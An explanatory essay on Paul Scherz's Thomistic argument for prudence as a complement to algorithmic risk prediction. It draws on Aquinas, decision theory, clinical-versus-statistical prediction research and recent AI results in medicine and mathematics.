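# Paul Scherz on Prudence as an Alternative to Algorithmic Prediction

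## What is algorithmic prediction, and why does Scherz object to deferring to it?

Algorithmic prediction means estimating what a person will do, or what will happen to them, from statistical patterns in past data. Lenders use it to predict who will repay, hospitals to predict who will fall ill, and video sites to predict what a viewer will watch next. When governments and companies use such estimates to make decisions about people or steer their behaviour, the practice is called algorithmic governance. Paul Scherz, a moral theologian at the University of Notre Dame, accepts that predictions are useful. He objects to deferring to them by letting a calculated probability settle a decision that he thinks belongs to prudence. He uses the word as the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas did, to mean practical wisdom rather than mere caution. Prudence in this sense is the virtue of reasoning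 well about what to do here and now for a good end.

### From genetics to moral theology

Scherz worked in genetics before he wrote about algorithmic prediction. According to the University of Notre Dame staff profile *Paul Scherz*, he earned a doctorate in genetics at Harvard in 2005 and held a postdoctoral fellowship in San Francisco. He then studied theology and finished a second doctorate, in moral theology, in 2014.

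Genetics changed while Scherz worked in it. In the 1990s researchers hoped to find the gene behind a disease and then cure it with a drug or by editing the gene. They learned that genes and diseases do not match up one to one. The field had plenty of data and expensive sequencing equipment but few simple cures, so "it has turned to predicting risk", Scherz said in a talk covered by Catholic Health World's *What are the risks of knowing more about risk?* (2025).

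A mail-order DNA test gives the customer a list of risks, such as a 2 percent higher risk of colon cancer and a 5 percent lower risk of diabetes. Scherz used this example in *‘Predictions of future danger’*, an interview with the theologian Charles Camosy for the Catholic news site The Pillar. He said that some people act drastically on such knowledge. Women with a genetic risk of breast cancer, for example, may have both breasts removed while they are still healthy. People who learn of a genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease can do nothing to prevent it and are left only with the worry. After noticing this way of thinking in genetics, Scherz began to find it in the rest of medicine, where doctors treat high cholesterol and high blood pressure although neither is itself a disease, and then in finance, insurance, public policy and social media.

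His main book on the subject is *Tomorrow's Troubles* (2022), whose title comes from the Sermon on the Mount ("do not worry about tomorrow"). It compares modern attempts to control future dangers with "classical understandings of prudence", according to his former staff profile at the University of Virginia, *Paul J. Scherz*. Scherz's curriculum vitae shows that he was working towards the book by 2017, when he published an article in *The Thomist* that used Aquinas's account of prudence to assess gene drives, a technique for spreading an engineered gene through a wild population. *Data Ethics, AI, and Accompaniment* (2022) deals with health systems that use AI to pick out their costliest patients for early treatment, and *The Ethics of Precision Medicine* (2024) covers preventive medicine as a whole.

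Scherz also writes as a member of the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, a circle of North American scholars studying AI. The Vatican's culture department invited him to join in 2020, as he recalled on a university podcast, ThinkND's *The New AI, Part 12* (2026). The group published its first book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024 and its second, *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2025. Scherz and the ethicist Brian Patrick Green edited the second book and were its lead authors, but eleven other people contributed, and its claims belong to the group.

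### One pill, a hundred people

A probability is a number for how likely an event is, and a risk is a possible harm that has been assigned a probability. Decision theorists compare risks by multiplying the probability of each harm by its severity, which *Three conceptions of risk* describes as the standard account. To calculate the expected value of a choice, they multiply the probability of each possible outcome by how good or bad it would be, then add up the results.

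The method can estimate how many people a treatment will help, but it cannot identify them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of every 100 people in a group will develop a disease in the next ten years, and that a daily pill lowers the number to 7 and never causes the disease in anyone. Of 100 people who take it, 90 would have stayed well anyway, 7 fall ill despite it, and 3 stay well because of it. Nobody can tell which 3, either beforehand or ten years later. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a 30 percent cut in risk, since 3 is 30 percent of 10, but it is equally true that 97 of the 100 people take the pill without benefit.

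A real drug can help a smaller share of the people who take it than the invented pill, which prevents one case for about every 33 people who take it. In *Case and Commentary* (2013), from the American Medical Association's ethics journal, a doctor tells a patient that between 60 and 100 people like him must take a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to prevent one death from a heart attack or stroke.

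If the disease counts as a loss of 100 points and ten years of pills and side effects as a loss of 2, a patient's expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10 points without the pill and 0.07 × 100 + 2 = 9 with it, so the patient should take it. If the pills and side effects count as a loss of 4 instead, the expected loss with the pill rises to 11, and the patient should not take it. A clinical trial can supply the 10% and 7% risks but not the score for the pills and side effects, which depends on who the patient is and what that person wants good health for. Scherz makes the same complaint about whole health systems. According to Word on Fire's *The Unexpected Risks of Precision Medicine* (2025), a sympathetic review, *The Ethics of Precision Medicine* holds that cost-benefit analysis cannot resolve conflicts over risk, partly because the comparison depends on which other values people choose to count.

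Another difficulty is that "ten in 100" describes a population, where anyone can check it by counting, but a single member of that population either falls ill or does not. A doctor who tells a patient "your risk is 10 percent" is giving her the figure for the group in which her records happen to place her. If the doctor then records that the patient's father had the disease, the patient moves to a different group with a different figure, though nothing in her body has changed.

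Physicians complained of this almost as soon as medicine had statistics. Davey Smith (2024) quotes an 1835 report in the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences on a colleague's figures for patients with stones. According to the report, the problem in applied medicine "is always individual", and "the masses remain entirely out of the question".

That goes too far, because a doctor who ignored results from large groups of patients would have no way of knowing that the pill works. The personalist theory of probability also offers a respectable reply to the whole complaint. On this theory, which the psychologist Baron (2017) relies on in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something. A 7 percent chance for one patient therefore makes sense, and the group's figure is the natural starting point for a doctor who knows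 nothing else about her.

Scherz can accept most of this. His objection has force when the doctor does know something else, and when the group's interest conflicts with the patient's. If ten million people take the pill, the health minister prevents 300,000 cases, but each person who takes it has a 3 in 100 chance of benefiting. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose saw that slightly reducing the risk of a great many people often improves a nation's health more than treating the few at high risk. John points out in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* that such policies may do little for each individual. In *No Acceptable Losses* (2023), Scherz traces this outlook to nineteenth-century social statistics, which encouraged people to see society as a population with a certain distribution of risks. He argues that one problem with this view is that it provides no stopping point, since a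 risk can always be reduced further.

### How calculating became a duty

For most of history, people attributed events to chance, causes or God's providence, and had no way to estimate how probable an event was. Scherz dates the change to the seventeenth century and the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who worked out how to divide the pot when gamblers stop a game early. Pascal then applied similar reasoning to belief in God. His wager used decision theory "for almost the first time in history", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*.

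Expected-utility theory began as a technique for gamblers and later became a standard of good sense. Utility is the worth of an outcome to the person choosing, and Baron describes the theory as "a normative standard for individual decision-making", meaning an account of how people ought to choose. Scherz thinks this standard has spread beyond textbooks. "To be rational now means to gamble", he writes, as quoted in Reading Religion's *Tomorrow's Troubles*. *Analyzing Anxiety*, a review in the magazine Law & Liberty, summarises his view that a responsible person today must calculate risks, and that the authorities regard someone who eats fatty food despite the odds as misguided and in need of re-education.

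Computer scientists adopted the same standard. The AI Research Group cites the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, "the best expected outcome". The group accepts this as a technical definition but finds it much too narrow as an account of human action.

The usual diagram for such reasoning is the decision tree. For the pill, the tree first splits into taking it and not taking it. Each branch then splits by chance into being ill or well, with probabilities of 7 and 93 percent with the pill and 10 and 90 percent without it. The analyst multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each choice, and picks the one with the higher total.

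The diagram is harmless as bookkeeping, but Scherz worries that people will take it for a picture of their lives. They then see all their possible futures at once, "as if they were lying together in the same plane", and every choice becomes a chance to choose wrongly. Even after choosing, they keep thinking about the options they rejected. In response, Scherz draws on the philosopher Henri Bergson, who held that time as people live it has no isolated point at which a fork could start. For Bergson, memory and feeling run through the whole decision, and the person drawing the diagram adds the distinct moment of choice afterwards.

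It is hard to say how many people live like this. Scherz argues here from the history of ideas and does not measure anyone's anxiety. Law & Liberty's reviewer, who is largely persuaded, admits to enjoying a beer while calculating the odds of a writing career. The method can't be applied to most everyday choices anyway. Reading Religion's reviewer remarks that one cannot run a quick Bayesian calculation on an invitation to drinks after work.

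### How governments came to prefer numbers

The preference for calculation in government had a political cause. Drawing on the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers*, the AI Research Group begins its history in the Jacksonian United States, around the 1830s, when a fierce egalitarianism made Americans distrust unelected experts. But legislators could not vote on every dam, so officials needed a way to decide that did not look arbitrary. They used cost-benefit analysis, putting a money value on everything a project would bring and everything it would cost, then comparing the totals. The US Army Corps of Engineers used this method to justify where it built dams and levees.

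During the twentieth century the method spread to environmental and health regulation, private companies and international bodies. Sentencing guidelines and mandatory minimum sentences then placed similar constraints on judges, after critics protested that punishments for the same crime varied from judge to judge. AI decision tools are the latest development, and they appeal for the same reason as the earlier methods, because they seem to depend on data alone. Britain trusted its elite civil service for longer, but that trust also broke down with the rise of populism and of public choice theory, which treats officials as people pursuing their own interests.

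The group reads all this as "a rejection of dependence upon the prudence of officials". It has some sympathy with the democratic motive, which it thinks fits with subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest body able to make a decision well should make it. But it argues that the remedy failed. Somebody still has to set a price on a human life or a beautiful landscape, and the public sees only the total. A citizen with a grievance also now struggles to find out whether the agency, the programmer or the company that sold the software is responsible.

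The historical connection between these practices is looser than grouping them together suggests. A mandatory minimum sentence is a fixed rule and involves no prediction. The analysis behind a levee forecasts floods and costs but doesn't judge individuals. Only the newer tools estimate what a particular defendant or benefit claimant will do. Distrust of discretion runs through the whole history, and anyone arguing for prudence has to address it whether or not a computer is involved.

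### The objection, and what Scherz concedes

Scherz objects to deferring to algorithmic prediction because he thinks it leads to overconfidence, anxiety and control. His example of overconfidence is the 2008 financial crisis. Bankers believed they had mastered the risk of loss with their models, so they borrowed too heavily, and the system collapsed when something unexpected happened. Searching for risks also creates anxiety, because the more conditions doctors screen for, the more healthy people learn that they are in danger, and the more of them receive treatments that have side effects. Finally, companies and governments use prediction to control people. A video site can use what someone watched last week to choose videos that will keep them watching, and a government can look for the circumstances that will nudge citizens towards the behaviour it prefers. Scherz told Camosy that the goal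 is sometimes unobjectionable, as when officials want people to eat vegetables or save for retirement, but he still thinks the method reflects a mistaken view of the person as something to predict and manage.

Better models weaken the charge of overconfidence, and a defender of prediction can fairly say that bad forecasts are a reason to improve forecasting. But better models also strengthen the charge about control, because an institution that predicts people more accurately can steer them more effectively.

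Scherz calls the tools of risk analysis "tremendously beneficial" and credits them with helping to solve problems of disease, famine and business failure. He says governments need them when they introduce new medicines and technologies, start large projects or prepare for epidemics and natural disasters. In medicine, he sees clear cases for reducing risk, such as drugs for people with hereditary high cholesterol and extra breast cancer screening for women with a family history of the disease. He wants prudence to complement such calculations, not replace them. *Tomorrow's Troubles* argues that the tools should serve as "an aid to deliberation", and that deliberation has to start by asking what the decision is for, which no dataset can settle.

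## What is prudence, and how does it reach a decision?

In the *Summa Theologiae*, a theology textbook he began in the 1260s, Aquinas follows Aristotle in defining prudence as "right reason applied to action" (New Advent's online English text, *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*). He argues that a prudent person has to know both the general principle and the single case, because nobody can apply one thing to another without knowing both. A doctor, for example, may know that one should be honest with the sick and still not know what to say to a particular patient.

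### Prudence and skill

Aquinas defines prudence as right reason about things to be done, and art, his word for skill in making things, as right reason about things to be made. In New Advent's *Question 57. The intellectual virtues*, he compares how deliberate mistakes reflect on each. A carpenter who spoils a joint on purpose may still be an excellent carpenter, whereas one who spoils it by accident lacks skill. But a person who knowingly does wrong shows less prudence than one who blunders.

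Aquinas holds that prudence, unlike a craft, requires moral virtues such as temperance and courage, which keep desire and fear in order. Reasoning about action starts from an end, so someone who wants the wrong things starts in the wrong place, whereas a craftsman's work is good or bad whatever the craftsman wants. A robber who plans a robbery brilliantly has only false prudence. A merchant or sailor who plans well for a good but limited purpose has true but imperfect prudence, because full prudence concerns the good of a whole life.

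Aquinas counts medicine as an art, but its means are so uncertain that doctors have to deliberate, which puts it somewhere between art and prudence. His account gives reasons to prefer a human to a more reliable machine when a decision concerns how someone should live, but not when a task has a product that people can check, such as a correct reading of an X-ray.

### Counsel, judgment and command

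A prudent decision has three stages, which Aquinas calls acts. Counsel is inquiry into what one could do, judgment is deciding which option is right, and command is carrying out that decision. Aquinas ranks command highest because practical reasoning aims at action, so someone who deliberates and judges well but then does nothing has failed at the most important stage. Aquinas also repeats Aristotle's advice to take counsel slowly and carry it out quickly.

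Many people are clever at finding options but choose poorly among them, so Aquinas assigns separate virtues to deliberation and judgment in New Advent's *Question 51. The virtues which are connected with prudence*. He uses the Greek names *euboulia* for the disposition to deliberate well, *synesis* for good judgment where the common rules apply, and *gnome* for the ability to judge cases that fall outside them.

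Aquinas illustrates *gnome* with the example of a deposit. The common rule is to give back what someone has left in your keeping, but Aquinas says it would be wrong to return it if the owner has become an enemy of your country. A person with *gnome* recognises that the rule fails here and judges by a higher principle. Aquinas adds that only God can take account of every such exception, though a discerning person will catch more of them than most people do.

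### The eight parts

Aquinas also lists eight abilities that a complete act of prudence needs. New Advent's *Question 48. The parts of prudence* compares them to the walls, roof and foundations of a house. Memory, understanding, docility, shrewdness and reason help a person know what to do, while foresight, circumspection and caution help the person do it. *The Summa Theologica* (1947), another English edition, has an article on each ability.

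| Part | What Aquinas means by it |
|---|---|
| Memory | Experience of past events, which shows what is true in most cases |
| Understanding | A right estimate of the particular end at stake, together with basic principles such as doing evil to nobody |
| Docility | Readiness to learn from others, especially the old and experienced, since no one person can consider every kind of case |
| Shrewdness | The ability to work out quickly for oneself what fits, above all when one has to act without warning |
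| Reason | Sound inference from what one knows to what one does not yet know |
| Foresight | Directing present actions towards a future end |
| Circumspection | Checking whether circumstances spoil a means that is good in itself, as when a show of affection fails because the other person suspects flattery |
| Caution | Avoiding the evils that come mixed with a good or that get in its way |

Scherz wants deliberation to start by asking what a decision is for, while Aquinas denies that prudence sets the ends of life. Aquinas thinks people know the basic goods by natural reason and use prudence to find the means to them. The two views only appear to conflict, because prudence also includes understanding, which is the ability to recognise which good is at stake in a given case. For example, everyone agrees that health and honesty are good, but it takes prudence to recognise that honesty is at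 stake in a particular conversation.

In *Prudence, Precaution, and Uncertainty* (2017), Scherz used the eight parts to assess the health benefits and ecological risks of gene drives. Suppose, for illustration, that a gene drive could suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Nobody had released such a drive in the wild when the article appeared, so an analyst could not estimate the probability of ecological damage from past releases. The eight parts suit this case because people can use them to guide an inquiry without such a record. Memory would lead them to study the nearest precedents, such as animals that farmers once imported to eat pests. Docility would lead them to consult ecologists and the people who live among the mosquitoes.

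In his account of caution, Aquinas separates evils that happen often, which people can understand and guard against, from rare ones. Nobody can foresee and guard against all the rare ones, but a prudent person can prepare to suffer less from them. For a gene drive, this seems to favour small trials and some way of stopping the spread, but it does not require banning everything whose harms are unknown.

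Scherz (2024) also lists in his curriculum vitae a 2018 article, *Risk, Prudence, and Moral Formation in the Laboratory*, from the *Journal of Moral Education*. It is part of a larger project, which Scherz described while teaching at the Catholic University of America, to identify the virtues that scientists need and the practices that would form them. Aquinas gives a reason to look at the workplace, since he holds that people acquire prudence by exercising it. On his account, this takes experience and time, so the young do not yet have prudence. If he is right, students in a laboratory learn technique and also pick up from senior colleagues which risks are worth running.

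### A forecast of death within the year

WYSO (2022), an American public radio station, described a hypothetical case based on software used at Stanford Hospital. A doctor is about to see a patient called Helen when an alert appears in Helen's record. An algorithm has calculated from her health data that she has a very high chance of dying within twelve months. Steven Lin, who heads Stanford's applied AI research team in health care, told the programme that AI can predict deaths "pretty accurately". We will assume that the doctor believes the prediction.

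The doctor considers the forecast at counsel, as a piece of evidence. It is serious evidence, since without it the doctor might have spent the appointment on Helen's cholesterol. But it is less informative than it appears, as a decision theorist would agree, because a decision tree needs a probability for each option and the alert supplies only one figure. That figure is roughly the chance of dying under the care that such patients usually get, so the doctor cannot learn from it whether a new treatment would lengthen Helen's life or whether stopping an old one would make her more comfortable.

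So the doctor has to keep inquiring. Through memory, the doctor recalls earlier patients and how they fared. Through docility, the doctor consults Helen herself and a colleague in palliative care, which treats pain and distress in serious illness. Through shrewdness, the doctor might notice that a run of emergency visits in Helen's record had a cause that has since been fixed. Understanding matters most, because the doctor has to find out what Helen wants from her remaining time. The same probability can support opposite decisions, because one patient with Helen's score may accept harsh treatment to reach a granddaughter's wedding in the spring, while another may want to be at home with as few appointments as possible.

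Then the doctor has to judge. As a rule, doctors tell patients what bears on their choices, and in most cases *synesis*, good judgment under the common rules, would lead the doctor to raise the forecast today. But suppose Helen buried her husband on Monday, or has said she does not want to hear odds. The rule exists so that patients can direct their own lives, and telling her the figure today could defeat that purpose. A doctor with *gnome*, good judgment about exceptions to the common rules, might ask how much she wants to know, or wait a week.

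A busy clinic makes command difficult. A doctor who decides to talk to Helen but closes the alert without doing so, because the next patient is waiting, has failed in prudence even if the decision was sound. The doctor also needs circumspection to choose when and where to speak, and caution to watch for harm that the conversation itself might do. AI and Faith, a multi-faith organisation concerned with the ethics of AI, published a Christian commentary on mortality forecasts. It accepts that forecasts can help with planning but warns that patients may feel bound to live or die by them. A doctor can also help a forecast come true by offering less treatment to a patient who is now expected to die.

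A hospital could skip most of this by letting the alert trigger a palliative care referral automatically. Even if the referral were right, Aquinas would find something missing, since he says that a good deed done on another's counsel is "not yet quite perfect". Helen can fairly object that she wants the right care and has no interest in whether her doctor's acts are perfect. I don't think Aquinas's remark answers her objection, because it concerns what the doctor needs to live well.

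Aquinas gives a better answer elsewhere in the *Summa*, where he allows that people who need guidance can be prudent if they recognise that they need it and can tell good counsel from bad. A doctor who meets both conditions may follow the software's advice. Helen benefits too, because someone has checked that the referral suits her.

Precision medicine fits prevention and treatment to an individual's genes and other data. In *Diagnosing Dignity in the Era of AI* (2026), a lecture Scherz gave at New York University in March and the Thomistic Institute released in May, he argues that AI-driven precision medicine can weaken prudence, subordinate both patients and clinicians to institutional control, and turn health into an endless management of risk.

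*The Ethics of Precision Medicine* gives as much attention to the patient's prudence as to the doctor's. In a passage quoted by Word on Fire, Scherz asks medicine to "aid the prudence, temperance, and courage of patients", which he thinks it can do only if it sets limits on prevention. He admires what he calls slow medicine. His example is Mercy House, where Ugandan nuns look after people in need without trying to maximise every measure of safety. He would still keep the new tools, and according to the bookseller Woodslane, the book suggests better ways to use them for people who are ill or at high risk. It also holds that preventing disease ultimately depends on social conditions. Helen is at high risk, so her alert is among the easier uses for Scherz to accept. The same software would trouble him more if it sent healthy forty-year-olds constantly updated estimates of their risk of disease.

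### Planning without total security

The Latin word *providentia* means both human foresight and God's providence, his care for the course of events. Aquinas derives the word "prudence" from it and considers foresight the chief of prudence's eight parts. He limits human foresight to things that people can do for the sake of an end.

Scherz told Camosy that no person or society can prevent all dangers, and that trying to do so distracts people from their true good. He said Christians should take due care of their families, jobs and societies and trust God with the rest. They will suffer like everyone else, he said, but God will support them and bring good out of their well-meant efforts.

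Trust therefore changes what a person expects from a plan. Helen would still make a will, choose someone to speak for her if she becomes too ill, and accept treatment that helps. She would not have to spend the year looking for one more test that might lower the number. Aquinas similarly thinks prudence can never be certain enough to remove all concern, but he blames excessive concern on too much fear and distrust.

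It is less clear how much care is due. Scherz suggests that people examine their motives. Law & Liberty reports his example of someone saving money, who should ask whether the aim is to meet basic needs or to have the retirement of their dreams. Asking this would reveal greed, but two equally devout parents could still disagree about how much life insurance to buy. Scherz himself calls the balance a difficult problem.

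### How much survives without the theology?

Most of the account of how people decide does not depend on Christian belief, because Christians did not invent it. Aquinas took the three acts of prudence from Aristotle and assembled its eight parts from Aristotle, Cicero and the late Roman writer Macrobius. He also distinguishes the prudence people acquire by practice, which an atheist can do, from the prudence God gives with grace.

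Other writers have applied similar ideas to risk without basing them on providence. *A virtue ethical account of making decisions about risk* holds that the ethics of such a decision depends on whether it was reasonable to take the risk, and not fundamentally on what happened afterward. *Prudence as an ethical foundation for risk management* applies the old contrast between true and false prudence to organisations. It explains true prudence mainly through generativity, a psychologist's term for concern for the next generation, and false prudence through narcissism and related traits.

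Scherz's grounds for calm are harder for a secular reader to keep. Such a reader can agree that total security is impossible and that chasing it wastes a life, but would then stop taking precautions when the burden of another one outweighs its benefit, which is again a cost-benefit calculation. Scherz's believer stops because he or she trusts God to look after the outcome.

Aquinas assumes that natural reason shows everyone the same basic goods. If people doubt that, public policy also faces a bigger problem than the clinic does. A doctor can still ask Helen what she wants, but a health ministry has millions of people to ask and will get conflicting answers. Law & Liberty's reviewer likewise thinks Scherz's approach is probably most helpful to individuals.

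### Prudent people generalise too

Aquinas's account of prudence rules out a contrast that would help Scherz's argument, between prudent people who attend to particulars and algorithms that deal only in averages. Aquinas says that single cases are infinite in number and no human mind can take them all in, but that experience "reduces the infinity of singulars to a certain finite number" that usually occur, and knowing those is enough for human prudence. He also says that in practical matters people must go by what happens in most cases, and that prudence sometimes argues from probabilities. A doctor who thinks "patients like Helen rarely see another winter" is putting her in a group, as the software does, but is drawing on far fewer patients than the software.

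Aquinas's account even gives the doctor a reason to listen to the software. He says experience comes from many memories, and a hospital's records hold more cases than any doctor can remember. Docility requires people to take seriously the opinions of those with more experience, even when those opinions are unproven. But Aquinas also trusts the old because they have come to a sound understanding of the ends of action, which a mortality score does not provide.

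Scherz also cannot base his argument on facts missing from the data. Helen's doctor can learn of the funeral by asking her, but if the hospital recorded bereavements, a model could use them too. The deposit example is harder to answer this way, because even a perfect forecast of what the enemy will do with the property would not settle whether to return it. That depends on the purpose of the rule about deposits.

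### Directing risk analysis

Scherz means prudence to direct risk analysis, so the two are complementary but not equal. In Aquinas's scheme, calculation is part of counsel, and the person who judges decides how much weight to give it. Scherz's example is school closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. He told Camosy that closures may have slowed the spread of the disease but did disastrous harm to schoolchildren and made many of them more likely to drop out. Analysts can estimate each of those risks, but someone still has to decide which matters more. Scherz complains that politicians now compete to control risks with little agreement on which to put first.

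Aquinas treats political prudence, which aims at the common good, as a different kind of prudence from the one people use to run their own lives. A health minister can therefore be right to offer a preventive pill to ten million people, and one of those people can also be right to decline it.

Scherz wants less calculation in private life. He told Camosy that many people are learning to apply managerial tools to daily life, and that he thinks this undermines some of their relationships, "which are never absolutely secure". A couple thinking of marriage can look up the divorce rate for people of their age and income, but Scherz worries about what happens to the marriage if they keep consulting that rate.

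## Can a predictive model do the work of judgment?

Prudence can improve on a calculation only if people bring something to a decision that the model lacks. Scherz and the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture argue that models miss unusual cases, cannot choose ends, neither understand nor create, and cannot answer for a decision. Psychologists have been testing the claim about unusual cases since the 1950s, and the evidence supports it less than its defenders would expect. The claim about answering for a decision hardly depends on how good the models become.

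### The unusual case

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work out a likely answer from statistical patterns in their training data. The AI Research Group argues that reasoning from past patterns "often breaks down in the face of the unfamiliar". It says people cope better because they use what the philosopher C. S. Peirce called abduction, which means guessing at an explanation for a surprising fact and then judging the fact in light of that explanation. Citing the writer Erik Larson, the group adds that nobody knows how to program abduction. It expects similar trouble in government, where AI works best on large populations and so serves a central agency better than a town with unusual circumstances.

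The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of judgment improving on a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that mostly favours statistical prediction. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to calculate a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in data about cinema-going, but anyone who knows what a broken leg is can see that he will probably stay home.

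Meehl also reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well experts and formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a student would do well or a parolee would reoffend. The formulas matched or beat the experts in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 such studies and found the formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the experts in only 6 to 16 percent. Experts did no better against the formulas when they had more experience, and did worse against them when they had interviewed the person. The interview result is awkward for a defence of prudence, because an interview is where a doctor would hear about a broken leg or a funeral. *Algorists Dream of Objectivity* summarises a 1996 review by Grove and Meehl as concluding that withholding the better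 method was "downright immoral".

Experts who can spot real broken legs can still lose to a formula if they also overrule it in too many cases that merely look special. Suppose a formula gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right. An expert reverses it in all 20 cases where a true broken leg makes it wrong, which raises the score to 820. But the expert also reverses it in 100 cases that only look special, and the formula was right in 80 of them. Those reversals gain 20 correct answers and lose 80, so the expert finishes with 760, 40 fewer than the formula alone.

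In practice, employers and judges often do worse when they override a test or an algorithm. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied firms that used a test to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The more often managers overrode the test, the sooner their hires left. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in an American city who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90 percent did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 percent did better.

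That last result gives Scherz some support. A tenth of the judges apparently had what Aquinas called *gnome*, good judgment about exceptions, which he never thought common. The AI Research Group likewise remarks that most virtue theorists have thought only a minority of people are perfectly wise. But if such judgment is rare, a court that lets every judge override the algorithm to benefit from the wise ones also gets the mistakes of the rest, and it may not know which judges are wise.

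Meehl's formulas used a few numbers, whereas recent systems can read a patient's whole file, so they miss fewer facts. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested one on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes such cases partly because they are unusual. The system asked questions and ordered tests step by step, and it reached the right diagnosis in about 80 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for experienced doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues, books or search engines, so the gap exaggerates the system's advantage over ordinary practice, but the system can clearly diagnose rare diseases.

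Most hospitals would use such a system alongside doctors. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, AI sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, and radiologists decided whom to call back. This arrangement detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without AI, without raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common, though that difference could be chance. Interim results had shown that the arrangement reduced the work of reading scans by 44 percent.

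Scherz can accept this finding, because reading a mammogram has a result that people can check, which in Aquinas's terms makes it closer to a craft than to prudence. The finding also fits *Clinical judgement in the era of big data and predictive analytics*, which contrasts mathematical approaches with narrative, virtue-based ones and argues for combining them. But the trial does not support the idea that doctors should trust their own reading over the machine's whenever a case feels unusual.

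### Choosing ends

Technology companies call software an "agent" when it works out its own steps towards a goal. The AI Research Group replies that developers set the goal in advance: "The ends are never at stake, only the means." It adds that an AI cannot refuse a task it is programmed to perform. Human beings, by contrast, adopt children, go on hunger strike and die for their friends, none of which serves a fixed biological goal of surviving and reproducing.

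This contrast is less sharp than it looks. Chatbots decline requests every day. The group could answer that developers trained them to decline, but parents and teachers train people too, and the group devotes a chapter to how others shape human agency. The group also doesn't think that people choose their ultimate end. Following Aquinas, it holds that everyone seeks happiness in a flourishing life, and that people deliberate about the particular goods that lead to it. An AI that aims to improve a patient's health, and must decide whether sleep or exercise matters more this month, is doing something with roughly the same structure.

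Still, somebody has to decide what a model will predict, and the accuracy of its predictions cannot show that this person chose well.

Many ethicists welcome health programmes that use AI to find costly patients as an example of the preferential option for the poor, the Catholic principle that the needs of the poor come first. In *Data Ethics, AI, and Accompaniment*, Scherz responds with ethnographic studies, in which researchers observed the programmes and found an emphasis on efficiency, containing costs and constantly evaluating patients. Fleming (2021), an ethnography of one such strategy called "hot spotting", similarly describes a financial way of thinking that has come to dominate health care and criminal justice in the United States. Scherz accepts that hospitals can run targeted programmes well.

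The best evidence for Scherz's worry comes from statisticians and doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was, and it predicted them well. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A more accurate forecast of costs would not have removed the injustice, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. People had to ask what the programme was for to notice this, although they needed a great deal of data to prove it.

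Disagreement about ends is also central to the dispute over criminal sentencing. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein object that human judgments vary arbitrarily, whereas a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. They cite a study in which 208 American federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on whether to send the offender to prison in only 3. In one fraud case, the average sentence was 8.5 years and the longest was life.

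The AI Research Group replies that real sentences differed mostly for legitimate reasons, because the crimes differed in their details and judges disagreed about what punishment is for. It relies on *Fear of Judging* (1998), by Kate Stith and José Cabranes. This reply is only partly convincing. In the study that *Noise* describes, every judge read identical cases, so the details of the crimes can't explain why the sentences differed. A judge who punishes to deter others will sentence differently from one who hopes to reform the offender. But defendants don't choose their judges, so a man who gets ten extra years because his judge believes in deterrence has still been unlucky.

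The group would do better to point out that a sentencing formula leaves the disagreement about punishment unresolved until someone picks a side. Whoever writes the formula decides how much deterrence counts, and every court then applies that decision. This may well be an improvement, since a legislature can debate the decision in public and voters can vote out the legislators, but making it would still require political prudence.

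### Understanding and creating

The AI Research Group links human freedom to what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called natality, the capacity to begin something new. The group says AI can only mimic this by "remixing preexisting patterns". In The Catholic Register's *Theologian warns against AI's false comforts*, Scherz similarly complains of "false analogies to human capacities" and repeats a researcher's remark that AI is "just statistics".

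AI's mathematical results in 2026 count against the statement about remixing. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification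 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Neither result had an earlier proof for the models to rearrange. The work does combine known techniques, but if that makes it remixing, most human mathematics is remixing too. Because of these results, the AI critic Gary Marcus's judgment that language models "have no obvious ways of performing logical inferences", which the group quotes with approval, is also out of date.

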